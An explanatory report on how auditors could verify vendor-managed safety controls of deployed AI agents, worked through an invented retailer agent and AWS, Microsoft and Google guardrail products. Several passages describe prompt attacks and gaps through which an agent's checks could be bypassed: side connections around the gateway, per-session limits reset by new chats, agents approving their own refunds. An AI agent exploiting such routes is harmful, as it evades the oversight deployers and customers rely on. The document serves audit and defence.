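# Can outside auditors verify the safety controls of deployed AI agents when vendors define those controls?

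## What the auditor is asked to confirm

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as looking up an order, changing a record or issuing a payment. An ordinary chatbot only writes text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, counted a product as an agent only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own and change things in its surroundings. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms on which businesses build agents for work such as sales, customer support and staff administration.

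The deployer is the business that puts an agent to use. It normally has a stated policy, a set of written rules for what the agent may and may not do. Customers, insurers, regulators or the deployer's own board may want an independent auditor to check whether the agent follows those rules.

The trouble starts with who runs the safety controls, which many deployers rent from a vendor, the company that supplies the model or platform. A managed control is one that the vendor operates as a service and the deployer can adjust only through the settings offered. For example, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), from Amazon's cloud company AWS, announced that customers could apply AWS's ready-made filters to their agents' actions.

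### Who states the policy and who runs the control

Cloud companies divide work with their customers under a shared responsibility model. In Microsoft's version, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, and the provider may choose to let the customer configure a control. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for everything from the model to the safety systems, while the customer remains responsible for the acceptable-use policy and human oversight, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. Microsoft also advises organisations to start with finished products, which require the least expertise. A deployer that follows this advice writes the policy but operates almost none of the technical systems.

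AWS divides responsibility in a similar way. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* makes the customer responsible for its company's requirements and the laws that apply to it. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* gives the customer control over the security it chooses to implement from the tools it has access to, so a deployer cannot choose a control that the vendor does not sell.

Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of platform and business user, in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's part. The business user cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the platform cannot foresee every use. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23, so an auditor cannot count on finding such evidence in public. Vendors may well hold evidence that they would show an auditor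 in confidence, since the study relied on public documents up to the end of 2025 and a little correspondence with developers.

Renting the control does not get rid of the liability. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recounts in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) how an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement policy. The coalition's remedy is to name exactly one accountable party for each component. It works through an attack in which someone slips instructions past a customer-service chatbot's filters and extracts personal data:

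- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such instructions.
- The cloud platform answers for keeping one customer's systems apart from another's.
- The application developer answers for the filters and the limits on data access.
- The deployer answers for having decided which data the chatbot could reach.

This is a sensible way to allocate blame. It also means that a business that builds its own application around a rented filter is responsible for a component it cannot inspect.

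### An invented example

The following case is invented. An online retailer sells household goods and some over-the-counter medicines. Its customer-service agent chats with customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. One cloud vendor supplies the model, the agent platform and the safety filters. The retailer's stated policy has three rules:

1. The agent may not refund more than $200 without a human's approval.
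2. The agent may not reveal one customer's data to another.
3. The agent may not give medical advice.

The retailer enforces the refund rule with a rule-based control, a fixed limit in the vendor's platform that blocks any larger payment until an employee approves it. To protect customer data, it restricts which database records the agent can read and turns on the vendor's filter for personal information. For medical advice, it relies entirely on another vendor filter. Both filters are classifier-based controls, in which a trained model judges each reply and sometimes makes mistakes.

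### Four claims inside one sentence

Suppose the retailer states that "the agent enforces its policy" and asks an auditor to confirm it. That statement contains four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

1. Coverage: every clause of the policy has a control.
2. Configuration: the deployer set each control as it says it did.
3. Execution: the control ran on every action it should have examined.
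4. Effectiveness: the control stops violations often enough.

To confirm coverage, an auditor needs a map from the policy's clauses to the controls. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed governance framework for agents, shows what such a map could look like. It matches each category of risk, such as data theft, to a coded rule that governs the agent's use of tools. A map can still omit necessary controls. Financial auditors look for such gaps with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction from its origin to the company's books and question staff along the way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees audits of US listed companies, recommends the method in *AS 2201* partly because it exposes these gaps. At the retailer, an auditor might follow a customer who asks for two refunds of $150 on the same order. If the limit applies to each payment separately, the control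 works as designed and $300 goes out with no human involved. The policy as written does not settle whether that is a violation.

For configuration, the auditor wants a dated copy of the settings in force and a history of changes to them. Ordinary mistakes, such as a refund limit set to $2,000 by mistake or a filter that records violations without blocking them, are fairly easy to find if the settings are all the auditor needs to see. However, a saved configuration version covers the deployer's choices, and the vendor may still be able to change the underlying classifier.

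To confirm that a control ran every time it should have, the auditor needs the control's own records and an independent count of the actions it was supposed to check. If the log shows 9,940 refund checks but the payment system shows 10,000 refunds, 60 refunds have no recorded check. An outsider dealing with an agent on someone else's servers has neither the records nor the count. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) offers a cryptographic method that lets a user verify that the declared safety filter ran for a particular response, without requiring the developer to disclose the rest of the agent.

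Proof that a filter ran does not show whether it was effective. In *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*, Shea Brown (2026) distinguishes the presence of a guardrail, which is a claim about architecture, from its reliability, which is a claim about evidence. Brown runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the point, but the distinction is correct. Showing effectiveness takes structured tests on cases where the correct answer is known, including cases designed to fool the control. The tests yield a miss rate, the share of violations that the control fails to stop.

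Somebody also has to decide what miss rate is acceptable, because the retailer's policy doesn't specify one. For the refund limit, the rate should clearly be zero, since comparing an amount with $200 involves no judgement. A medical-advice filter will miss some replies, so the retailer has to pick a figure before an auditor can confirm that the filter works "often enough".

The claims also have to be combined, because the filter's coverage and its catch rate multiply. If the medical filter examines 98% of replies and catches 90% of the violations among them, it stops 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, of all violations. This assumes that skipped replies are no more likely to contain violations than the rest. The true figure is lower if the filter tends to skip replies in long conversations and those are the conversations in which customers describe their symptoms.

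### What makes it an audit

People use "audit" for almost any outside check. Accountants have a narrower notion, the assurance engagement. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements. The work must involve three parties, deal with a subject that someone can assess, measure it against suitable criteria, rest on enough good evidence, and end in a written report.

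ISAE 3000 is the international standard for such work outside financial statements. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the three parties are the practitioner who does the work, the party responsible for the subject matter, and the intended users of the result. Here they would be the auditor, the retailer and, say, the retailer's insurer. The retailer makes a claim about its agent. The auditor judges that claim against criteria, which the stated policy has to supply or at least lead to. The auditor gathers evidence and writes a conclusion with one of two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance supports a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to the auditor's attention that suggests a material error.

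Before the work begins, the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the auditor must expect to be able to get the evidence. If these preconditions are not met and the client cannot fix them, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The rule "no medical advice" may not meet the requirements for criteria. If a customer asks whether to take a tablet with food and the agent repeats the instruction on the packet, two careful auditors could disagree about whether that breaks the rule. Until the retailer defines "medical advice", they have nothing to measure the agent's answer against. If the vendor will disclose nothing about its filter, the auditor may also have no reason to expect the necessary evidence.

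Auditors also distinguish suitable design from operating effectiveness. A control is suitably designed if it would meet its objective when people operate it as prescribed. It operated effectively if it worked as designed, which for a claim about a whole year means throughout that year. The PCAOB draws this distinction for controls over financial reporting, so applying it to agents is an analogy, though a close one. For example, a $200 limit that covers every route by which money can leave is suitably designed, but if an engineer switched it off for a week in March, it did not operate effectively that week.

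Classifiers do not fit this scheme well. Suppose the medical filter runs on every reply, exactly as the vendor built it, but misses a third of the violations. Auditors would call this a design fault, but they could find it only by testing the filter, not by reading the design documents or a full year of logs showing that it ran. The effectiveness claim therefore needs its own evidence, and an auditor who treats a classifier like a spending limit can approve a control that does very little.

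The kinds of evidence also differ in strength. The PCAOB ranks them from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing the work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. For the refund rule, an auditor can perform the control again with a spreadsheet, by taking every refund from the ledger and checking the large ones for an approval. To do the same for the medical filter, the auditor needs the same version of the classifier, which the vendor holds.

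### Red-team exercises and vendor tests

In a red-team exercise, testers deliberately try to make the agent break its rules. These exercises are good at finding failures, and the PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. If a tester gets the retailer's agent to reveal another customer's address, that disproves the claim that the agent never reveals such data, but not the claim that it rarely does. A control can deviate occasionally and still count as effective. Red-teamers choose the attempts most likely to succeed, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often the agent fails in ordinary use. A team that finds nothing may have run out of time or ideas. An auditor can use red-team findings as evidence, but the exercise by itself doesn't provide an opinion against agreed criteria.

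A vendor's own test has a different weakness, which is a conflict of interest. The vendor knows its classifier better than anyone and can run far more cases than an outsider could, but it also wants to sell the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict at the companies that build the most advanced models, where deployment deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a system early. Outside assessors have less of a conflict but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. A vendor's average result may also be a poor guide to how well the classifier works for one retailer's customers, who ask about cough syrup in several languages.

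Brundage and colleagues leave aside companies that only deploy other people's systems, but add that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model or system had also been audited. This looks stricter than necessary for the refund rule, because a limit outside the model blocks a $500 refund whatever the model writes, and the ledger shows whether the limit worked. For the medical rule, the condition is hard to avoid.

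### Who holds the evidence for each rule

| Rule | Control | The retailer holds | The vendor holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund over $200 without approval | Fixed limit on refunds | Payment ledger, approval records, the limit's setting | Log of each decision to allow or block |
| No revealing another customer's data | Database restriction, plus the vendor's personal-data filter | Database permissions, query logs, chat transcripts | The filter's versions, decision logs and test results |
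| No medical advice | Vendor's medical-advice filter | Definition of medical advice, the filter's settings, chat transcripts | The classifier, its update history, test results, and the record of which replies it examined |

The retailer holds nearly all the records needed to check the refund rule. An auditor could check a year of outcomes without speaking to the vendor, and would need the vendor's log mainly to explain any large refund that got through.

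The retailer's database permissions and the vendor's filter can both enforce the data rule. If the database lets the agent read only the records of the customer who has logged in, most leaks become impossible, and the retailer can prove the restriction from its own permissions and query logs. The filter then has to catch the rest, such as an employee's note in one customer's file that mentions another customer by name. How much an auditor needs from the vendor therefore depends on which leaks only the filter can stop.

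Checking the medical rule depends most on the vendor, but the retailer can do part of the work with its transcripts. It could pay pharmacists to read a random sample and count the replies that gave medical advice, which would show how often customers received it. Calculating the filter's miss rate also requires the number of violations the filter stopped, and those replies never reached a customer. If the vendor's service does not pass its record of blocked replies to the retailer, the auditor has to ask the vendor for it.

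## How vendor-managed safety controls work and what customers can change

A customer tells the retailer's agent that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a $240 refund. Software can check the exchange at several points between that message and the agent's reply, and the retailer and its vendor divide the work differently at each point. AWS sells two products that cover these points. Bedrock Guardrails is a set of text filters, and AgentCore is a platform for running agents and connecting them to tools.

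### One refund request, step by step

In a typical set-up on AWS, the request goes through five steps:

1. The vendor's classifiers check the customer's message for harmful content and for prompt attacks, in which someone tries to override the agent's instructions. The retailer chooses which categories to turn on, how strict each filter should be, and whether a detection blocks the message or only leaves a record.
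2. The model receives the message together with the retailer's standing instructions and a list of tools. The retailer writes the instructions and chooses the model. The model's developer has already influenced, through training, which requests the model refuses.
3. The model proposes a tool call, a short structured request that names the refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. The retailer defines the tool and its fields.
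4. A gateway, which is a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, compares the request with the retailer's rules and allows or denies it. The vendor runs the gateway and the retailer writes the rules. The $200 limit stops the refund here until an employee approves it.
5. After the tool returns its result, the model writes a reply, and the vendor's classifiers check it before the customer receives it. The retailer can make this check stricter or looser than the one in step 1.

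Customers can also apply a text filter to only users' messages or only the agent's replies. Bedrock Guardrails applied its safeguards to both by default until AWS let customers choose, in an update described in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). An auditor therefore has to check both settings, because a medical filter that examines only users' questions would miss advice that the agent gives unprompted.

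The permission check in step 4 is the hardest to bypass through prompting, because it runs outside the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives this as a reason for moving controls out of the code. But the check covers only requests that go through the gateway. If a developer gave the agent a direct connection to the payment system for testing and forgot to remove it, refunds sent through that connection would bypass the check. An auditor can look for such connections without the vendor's help by finding out which software holds credentials for issuing refunds.

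The filters that AWS extended to agents' actions in June 2026 run at this checkpoint and examine what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. At launch they worked in five AWS regions, the areas where AWS groups its data centres. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) had listed thirteen regions for the rules three months earlier. A retailer running its agent in Frankfurt could therefore have had the refund limit but not the new filter.

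The addition matters because AWS warns that its ordinary text filter for personal data neither blocks nor masks personal information that the model writes into a tool call. Suppose the retailer's agent tries to email one customer's address to another customer. The text filter would miss it, but a filter at the gateway could catch it if someone at the retailer had written a rule covering the email tool's message field.

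### Rules that people can read

Customers write AgentCore's rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. In an example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a rule lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds on the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. Three principles settle every case:

- The gateway denies any request that no rule permits.
- A rule that forbids a request overrides any number of rules that permit it.
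- A request goes through only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

Anyone who can read the rules can predict the outcome of a given request. With a $500 refund limit, for example, a $499 refund always passes and a $501 refund always fails.

Readable rules can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* requires refunds to be "limited to $500 or less", but its example rule allows only amounts below $500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but AWS developed Cedar and wrote the example to teach it. An auditor can find this kind of error by comparing one line of code with one line of policy.

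A Cedar rule is also limited in what it can refer to. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, it can use the caller's identity, the tool and the values in the tool's input fields. It cannot use the conversation unless the retailer passes some of it in as an input field. A rule can therefore cap refunds at $200, but it cannot check whether the coffee machine was really broken.

AWS supports a second rule language, Dogwood, whose rules can also use the history of the current session. With it, a customer can require an approval before a payment or keep a running total under a budget.

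### Scores that they cannot

A classifier, by contrast, scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold that the customer can choose. The score comes from a trained model with a very large number of internal values, and an auditor would learn little from reading them even if the vendor shared them.

AgentCore can place such a score inside a readable rule. Jinno (2026), a consultant at the Japanese IT company Classmethod, tested this in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* with a rule that forbids any request whose violence score exceeds 0.2, the default. The gateway blocked the English sentence "i will kill you" every time. In one set-up, it blocked a violent Japanese sentence three times out of four. Jinno attributes the inconsistency to the score being close to the threshold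 and varying slightly from run to run.

Four requests are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the same text can get different treatment under an unchanged rule. AWS describes enforcement at the gateway as deterministic, which is accurate for the comparison of a score with 0.2 but misleading for the score itself. An auditor can learn the threshold by reading this rule, but can't tell from it which sentences will score above or below that threshold.

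Bedrock's content filters give customers coarser control. The classifier assigns each text one of four levels of confidence that it is harmful (none, low, medium or high), and the customer picks one of four filter strengths. The strength names are easy to misread. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "Low" strength blocks only text classified as harmful with high confidence, while "High" strength blocks everything above "none".

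Microsoft and Google sell similar filters. As of 2025, customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service chose how severe a text had to be before the filter blocked it, and needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off completely. Customers of Google's Model Armor chose a confidence level, much as AWS customers do. A mild but unmistakable insult has low severity and high confidence, so a "medium" setting at Microsoft need not block the same things as a "medium" setting at AWS. An insurer that asked all its clients to set their filters to "medium" would therefore be asking for different filtering from different clients.

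### What is adjustable and what is fixed

The table sets out the division for AWS's controls and for the safeguards inside the model.

| Control | The customer can set | The customer cannot change or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls | The rules, and whether each one blocks or only records | The gateway software that applies them |
| Harmful-content filters | Strictness for each category, separately for messages and replies | The list of categories, the classifier, the boundaries between confidence levels |
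| Denied topics | Up to 30 topics, each with a name, a definition and sample phrases | How the classifier applies a definition to a given text |
| Personal-data filter | Which types of data to detect, custom text patterns, whether to block or mask | The classifier behind the built-in types |
| The model's own refusals | The choice of model and the instructions given to it | The developer's training, and any filters the developer runs itself |

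Lists of a deployer's controls often omit the safeguards in the last row. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and some also run their own classifiers against the most dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Customers normally can't adjust either safeguard, but both affect the retailer's results. The retailer's model may already avoid recommending doses of medicine, in which case few such answers reach the medical filter and it looks more effective than it is. If the retailer switches to a newer model that answers these questions more freely, more advice will reach the filter and more will get past it, even if the filter's settings stay the same.

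Even the settings that customers control can be misread. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that AgentCore has two switches for trying out rules without blocking anything. One applies to a single rule and the other to the gateway's whole set of rules, and the switch for the whole set takes precedence. An administrator can therefore see the refund limit marked "ACTIVE" in the list of rules while the gateway blocks nothing. A screenshot of the rule would be accurate but wouldn't show this, so an auditor also needs to ask for the gateway's own setting.

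### Fitting the retailer's policy into the settings

The refund rule is, for the most part, the easiest of the three to translate. The retailer writes a condition that the amount must be no more than 200. Larger refunds need a human's approval, which Cedar can check only if it appears among the tool's inputs. With Dogwood, the retailer can create an approval tool and permit a large refund only if an approval came earlier in the same session and no other refund has used it. The retailer must also ensure that only employees can trigger that tool, because otherwise the agent could approve its own refunds. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* notes that a rule can count approvals but cannot check that they came from different people, which is a problem for a company that requires approval from two different managers.

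If a customer asks for two refunds of $150, Dogwood can add up the refunds in a session and deny the second one. However, the total resets with each new session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that such a limit "is not a security control against a determined caller". If the retailer's website opens a new session for every chat, the customer can get around the limit by starting a new chat. The retailer would do better to track the total for each order in its own payment system, where an auditor can also test it.

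The rule about other customers' data depends on whose information the agent shares, but the personal-data filter recognises only types of information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The agent may tell Maria her own delivery address but not João's, and the filter can't distinguish the two addresses. Blocking all addresses will annoy Maria, and allowing them leaves João's unprotected. A custom text pattern can detect the retailer's customer numbers, but it can't identify whose they are either.

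The retailer's restriction on database records depends on the customer's identity, and a gateway rule can enforce it by comparing the customer number in each request with the customer's login. This works only if the login reaches the gateway. If the agent connects under a single service account for all customers, every request comes from the same caller, and the rule can't check which customer it is for.

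The medical rule loses the most because none of AWS's ready-made categories covers medical advice. The retailer has to define a denied topic, a subject that the filter should keep out of the conversation. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives the maximum length of the definition as 200 characters in the older Classic tier of the filter and 1,000 in the newer Standard tier, and the customer picks the tier. AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig* reference page conflicts with this, giving 200 as the maximum without mentioning tiers.

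Suppose the retailer has followed its auditor's advice and defined medical advice properly:

> The agent may not diagnose a condition, recommend a medicine or dose, or advise on whether a product is safe for a particular person. It may repeat the instructions printed on a product's packaging and tell anyone who describes an emergency to call an ambulance.

This invented clause runs to about 260 characters, which exceeds the Classic tier's limit of 200. The retailer could move to the Standard tier, which also supports many more languages than Classic's English, French and Spanish. But Standard requires the customer to let AWS process text in more than one region, so a company that has promised to keep its data in one place may have to stay with Classic.

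The main problem is the second sentence, and a higher character limit would not solve it. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* tells customers to leave exceptions and instructions out of a definition. That leaves something like "Diagnosis of a condition, recommendation of a medicine or dose, or guidance on whether a product is safe for a particular person", which fits easily into either tier but no longer mentions the packaging or the ambulance. The retailer can add five sample phrases of up to 100 characters each, but these are examples of text to block, so they cannot state the exceptions either.

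The filter may now block a reply that quotes the dose printed on a box of paracetamol, although the policy allows it. If the retailer removes doses from the definition to prevent this, the filter may let through a dose that the agent made up. Either choice can be reasonable, but the auditor needs to know that someone made it, because the filter now enforces a different rule from the policy. A perfect score on the filter's own definition would therefore not prove compliance with the policy.

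The medical filter also covers fewer of the five steps. Jinno found that in July 2026, rules at the gateway could use classifiers for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information, but not for denied topics such as medical advice. The medical rule therefore depends on the checks around the model's input and output, and both might miss advice that the agent sends through a tool, such as email.

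### Having a model translate the policy

Companies have hundreds of rules spread over many documents, and few will convert them all by hand. AgentCore translates rules from plain English into Cedar, then checks the result for conditions that no request could satisfy and for rules that permit or forbid too much. AWS advises customers to be precise and warns against rules such as allowing transfers "when the amount is reasonable". Following this advice makes a company choose a specific number, which improves its policy. The automatic checks would probably still miss the $500 mistake, because "below 500" is a sensible rule, even though the company wanted a different one.

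A more ambitious approach comes from two researchers at the data-storage company Pure Storage. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, start from the design documents that software teams write anyway. Their system works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the documents, picks out sentences that state a security rule, and sorts them into allowed inputs, forbidden inputs, allowed outputs and forbidden outputs. A second model checks the sorting, and the system attaches examples from the documents.
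2. The system writes the rules and examples out as instructions for another language model, which will act as the classifier. Security engineers approve the instructions, reject them or ask for changes.
3. In operation, the classifier reads each input and output, decides whether the rules allow it, and gives a short reason. The software then allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert.

An auditor can read the instructions and trace each one to a sentence in a document, which is not possible with any ready-made filter, but the model that follows the instructions is still as opaque as any other classifier.

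Kholkar and Ahuja tested the system on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for a security team. At the first stage, they compared the extracted rules with a list written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules for the human-resources application and 19% of those for the security team. The other three models found between 3% and 18%. If the system fails to extract a rule, that rule is missing from the finished control, and a reviewer who reads only the instructions may approve them without noticing. To find missing rules, the reviewer has to go back to the original documents, which is much of the work the system was meant to save.

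At the enforcement stage, they used 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application, including some attacks. The figures are shares of correct decisions:

| Model acting as classifier | Human resources, inputs / outputs | Security team, inputs / outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% / 71% | 70% / 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% / 59% | 66% / 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% / 32% | 42% / 41% |

The smallest model did worse than chance, which would get about half of these decisions right. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that GPT-4o's results are useful for a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to people. That may be so, but an auditor could not use the figures to support a claim about enforcement. They don't show how often the model allows what the policy forbids, because they combine those errors with cases where it blocks what the policy allows. The test sets are also small, and Kholkar and Ahuja tuned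 their instructions mainly for GPT models. Newer models would very likely score higher, but the loss of rules during extraction is a more lasting concern, because nobody would notice it without a complete list of rules to compare with.

### When the vendor owns the checkpoint

However good the rules are, something has to apply them to every action. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they happen. He describes four places to put the check, and they differ mainly in what the deployer has to control:

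- A gateway on the network is hard to bypass if the deployer makes sure that all traffic goes through it.
- Code inside the agent has the most information about what the user asked for, but a bug or a forgotten connection can go around it.
- A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass. It registers only low-level events, such as a program opening a connection, and cannot tell a refund from a stock query.
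- A hook inside the vendor's service is the only choice for agents that run entirely on the vendor's computers, such as Microsoft Copilot. Before each action, the vendor's software asks a policy service chosen by the customer whether to proceed.

With the vendor's hook, the customer controls only the policy. Errico concludes that resistance to bypass then "depends entirely on vendor implementation". The vendor might call the hook before every action, skip it for some tools, or call it and proceed without waiting for the answer. The customer would find these cases hard to tell apart because its policy service receives only the requests the vendor chooses to send.

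For this reason the specification sets requirements for vendors. The hook must run before the action has any effect. The vendor must support five decisions: allow, deny, change the request, ask a person, or wait for more information. It must pass on at least the tool, the operation, its parameters, the user's identity and the session, and let the customer export a record of each action. It must also offer a setting that denies the action if the customer's policy service does not answer in time. These would make good contract clauses, and an auditor could use them as a list of questions. However, AARM is a proposal by an independent researcher, and vendors are not required to follow it.

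AgentCore is a gateway, but it does not fit neatly into any of the four because AWS runs it and evaluates the customer's rules on its own systems. In one respect, this requires more trust than the vendor's hook, where the decision is made in a service that the customer chose. The retailer can still configure its payment system to accept refund requests only from the gateway, so that an agent cannot issue refunds through a forgotten side connection. Errico recommends checks at the tools themselves for agents whose vendors offer no hook, but for the refund rule they are useful even when the vendor offers one. If the payment system itself refuses refunds above $200 without an approval, a fault in AWS's gateway cannot release the money.

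A control's behavior when it fails also matters. Jinno found two such failures by accident. When one rule covered models from two different providers, the gateway could not evaluate it for one of them and denied every request to that provider, including harmless ones. When an agent sent its replies in small pieces as it wrote them, as happens in most chat windows, a rule that checks replies blocked them all. Both failures blocked traffic instead of letting it through unchecked, but in the second case the retailer's team may well switch off the check to get its chat window working again.

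### The case for renting

For most companies, building their own filters would be a mistake. Kholkar and Ahuja's small models, the kind a company could easily run itself, got between 32% and 66% of decisions right. Attackers keep finding new ways to phrase a prompt attack, and a vendor with thousands of customers will see them sooner than a retailer with two security engineers. The vendor can also fix the classifier once for all its customers. A company's own filter tends to stop improving when its author moves to another team.

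Renting also makes it easier to apply the same rules everywhere. AWS argues that a company can set its limits once for all its agents and tools. AWS is selling the product, but the advantage is real, and it helps auditors too. If six teams at the retailer build twelve agents, each with its own refund check, an auditor has to read twelve pieces of code. With one gateway, the auditor reads one set of rules and checks whether all twelve agents go through the gateway.

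The same centralisation spreads mistakes. If the vendor's classifier is weak in Portuguese, it is weak for every customer with Portuguese speakers. The regular updates that keep the classifier useful can also change its behaviour between the auditor's test and the end of the year. A retailer that ran its own classifier could freeze it and let the auditor test the exact copy in use.

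## What must be documented and versioned

Suppose a customer complains in September that the retailer's agent told her in April to double her dose of an allergy medicine. To investigate, an auditor has to know which policy, instructions, model and filters were in use on the day of the chat. The retailer has probably changed some of them since, and the vendor may have changed others. Unless somebody recorded the changes, the auditor can only test the agent as it is in September.

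### Eight parts to record

The retailer can record most of what determines its agent's behaviour. The system prompt in the table is the set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

| Part | What to record, with dates | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | Full text and approvals | Retailer |
| System prompt | Exact wording sent to the model | Retailer, plus the vendor for any text it adds |
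| Model | Exact name, version and settings | Retailer for the name, vendor for what runs behind it |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool, its input fields and the data it can reach | Retailer |
| Control settings | Filter settings, gateway rules, tier, region, and whether each control blocks or only records | Retailer |
| Vendor's classifier | The build in use, meaning the exact trained model | Vendor only |
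| Thresholds | The strictness the retailer chose, and the score at which the vendor calls a text "medium" | Retailer for its choice, vendor for the score |
| Exceptions | Exempted phrases, users or tools, and any temporary switch-off | Whoever granted them |

The retailer should save the system prompt that its software actually sent, because the approved text in a document folder may not match it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which ran with altered system prompts three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates.

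The record should also include settings left at their defaults, because these can differ between models. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* describes one such difference between two of Anthropic's models. If a request to Claude Sonnet 5 leaves out the setting for "thinking", in which the model reasons before it answers, thinking is on. Sonnet 4.6 had a different default. A retailer could therefore switch models without changing its own settings and still get different behaviour. AWS had also wrongly told customers that they couldn't turn thinking off in Sonnet 5, and it corrected the page in August 2026. The retailer should keep dated copies of the vendor pages it relies on, because those pages may have changed by the time an auditor reads them.

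Exceptions are easy to lose track of because people often make them in a hurry. Google's Model Armor lets customers write lists of words and patterns to reduce false alarms. An employee who adds one common word to such a list could change the result for thousands of messages without changing the strength of any filter.

### What an AWS version number fixes

AWS calls a saved set of filters and settings a guardrail. The retailer edits a working draft and then creates a numbered version, which AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines as a snapshot of the guardrail at that moment.

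The snapshot is good evidence of what the retailer chose. AWS's *View information about guardrail versions* explains that customers can retrieve an old version and read its filter strengths, the types of personal data it covers and the definition of each denied topic. The auditor investigating the April complaint can therefore read the definition of medical advice that applied in April, unless the retailer has deleted that version, which AWS allows.

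The auditor must also establish that the agent used that version on that day. AWS's access permissions cover a guardrail as a whole, so an application with permission to use version 7 may also be able to use version 3. The auditor can confirm the version from the details that AWS can return with each check. These include the guardrail's identifier, its version, and whether the application requested the guardrail or the account imposed it, according to AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails*. If the version reads "DRAFT", the agent was using the working copy. AWS's *UpdateGuardrail* shows that edits go into that copy, so they could have reached customers without a new version number.

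Edits by the retailer's staff also appear in CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions in a customer's account. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated* (Pedrinazzi, 2026) presents an experimental rule that alerts when someone edits a guardrail, since an attacker might do so to weaken it. The rule would not catch a change that AWS makes to its own classifier, because nobody in the retailer's account has edited anything.

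None of these records identifies the classifier. Neither the settings that customers can retrieve nor the details of each check include a field for its build. When a customer creates a version, AWS returns only the guardrail's identifier and the version number, according to AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion*.

The safeguard tier looks more promising. AWS presents the choice between Standard and Classic as "control over when to adopt new capabilities or maintain consistency". A customer could reasonably conclude that the filters stay the same until the customer changes tier.

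On 19 November 2025, AWS upgraded the Standard tier's content filters, prompt-attack filter and denied topics to handle computer code better. According to AWS's document history, the upgrade came "without requiring changes to existing configurations". The retailer's medical rule is a denied topic, so the upgrade may have affected it.

AWS does not say whether numbered versions kept the old classifier. Its pages on versions and tiers contain no classifier build identifier and no commitment to keep a build constant, so a version number or tier is not proof of which classifier was running. AWS may well freeze the classifier behind each numbered version, but an auditor who needs to know should ask AWS in writing.

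AWS did announce the November upgrade publicly, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025), on the day of its release. A retailer reading the announcement would have learned that the filters now examined comments and variable names in code, but not whether they judged questions about cough syrup differently. Same-day notice also leaves customers no time to test the old filter before the upgrade.

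### How other vendors version their filters

Google used to change Model Armor's filters in place and describe the changes in dated notes. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list one such change on 27 February 2026. Until then, the filter skipped a text if the customer declared it to be in Spanish but the software detected Portuguese. Since then, the filter has examined such texts in the declared language. For a shop with customers in both languages, the change could have suddenly increased the share of messages that the filter examined.

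In May 2026 Google introduced numbered filter versions. Customers can select a number, or a label such as "Latest" or "Stable" that Google moves from one version to the next. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* recommends a number for critical systems, to prevent changes in how the filter detects threats. However, *Model Armor filter version history* lists a 20 July upgrade to the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content under version 3, which came out in May. A retailer that chose version 3 in June may therefore have had a different filter in August. An auditor should record the date along with the version number, and ask Google what stays the same within a numbered version.

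The same label can also refer to different versions in different regions, so telling an auditor "We use the stable version" is not enough. On 18 September 2026, Google moved "Stable" to version 3 in most regions but left it at version 1 in South Korea, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Melbourne was due to move to version 3 a week later.

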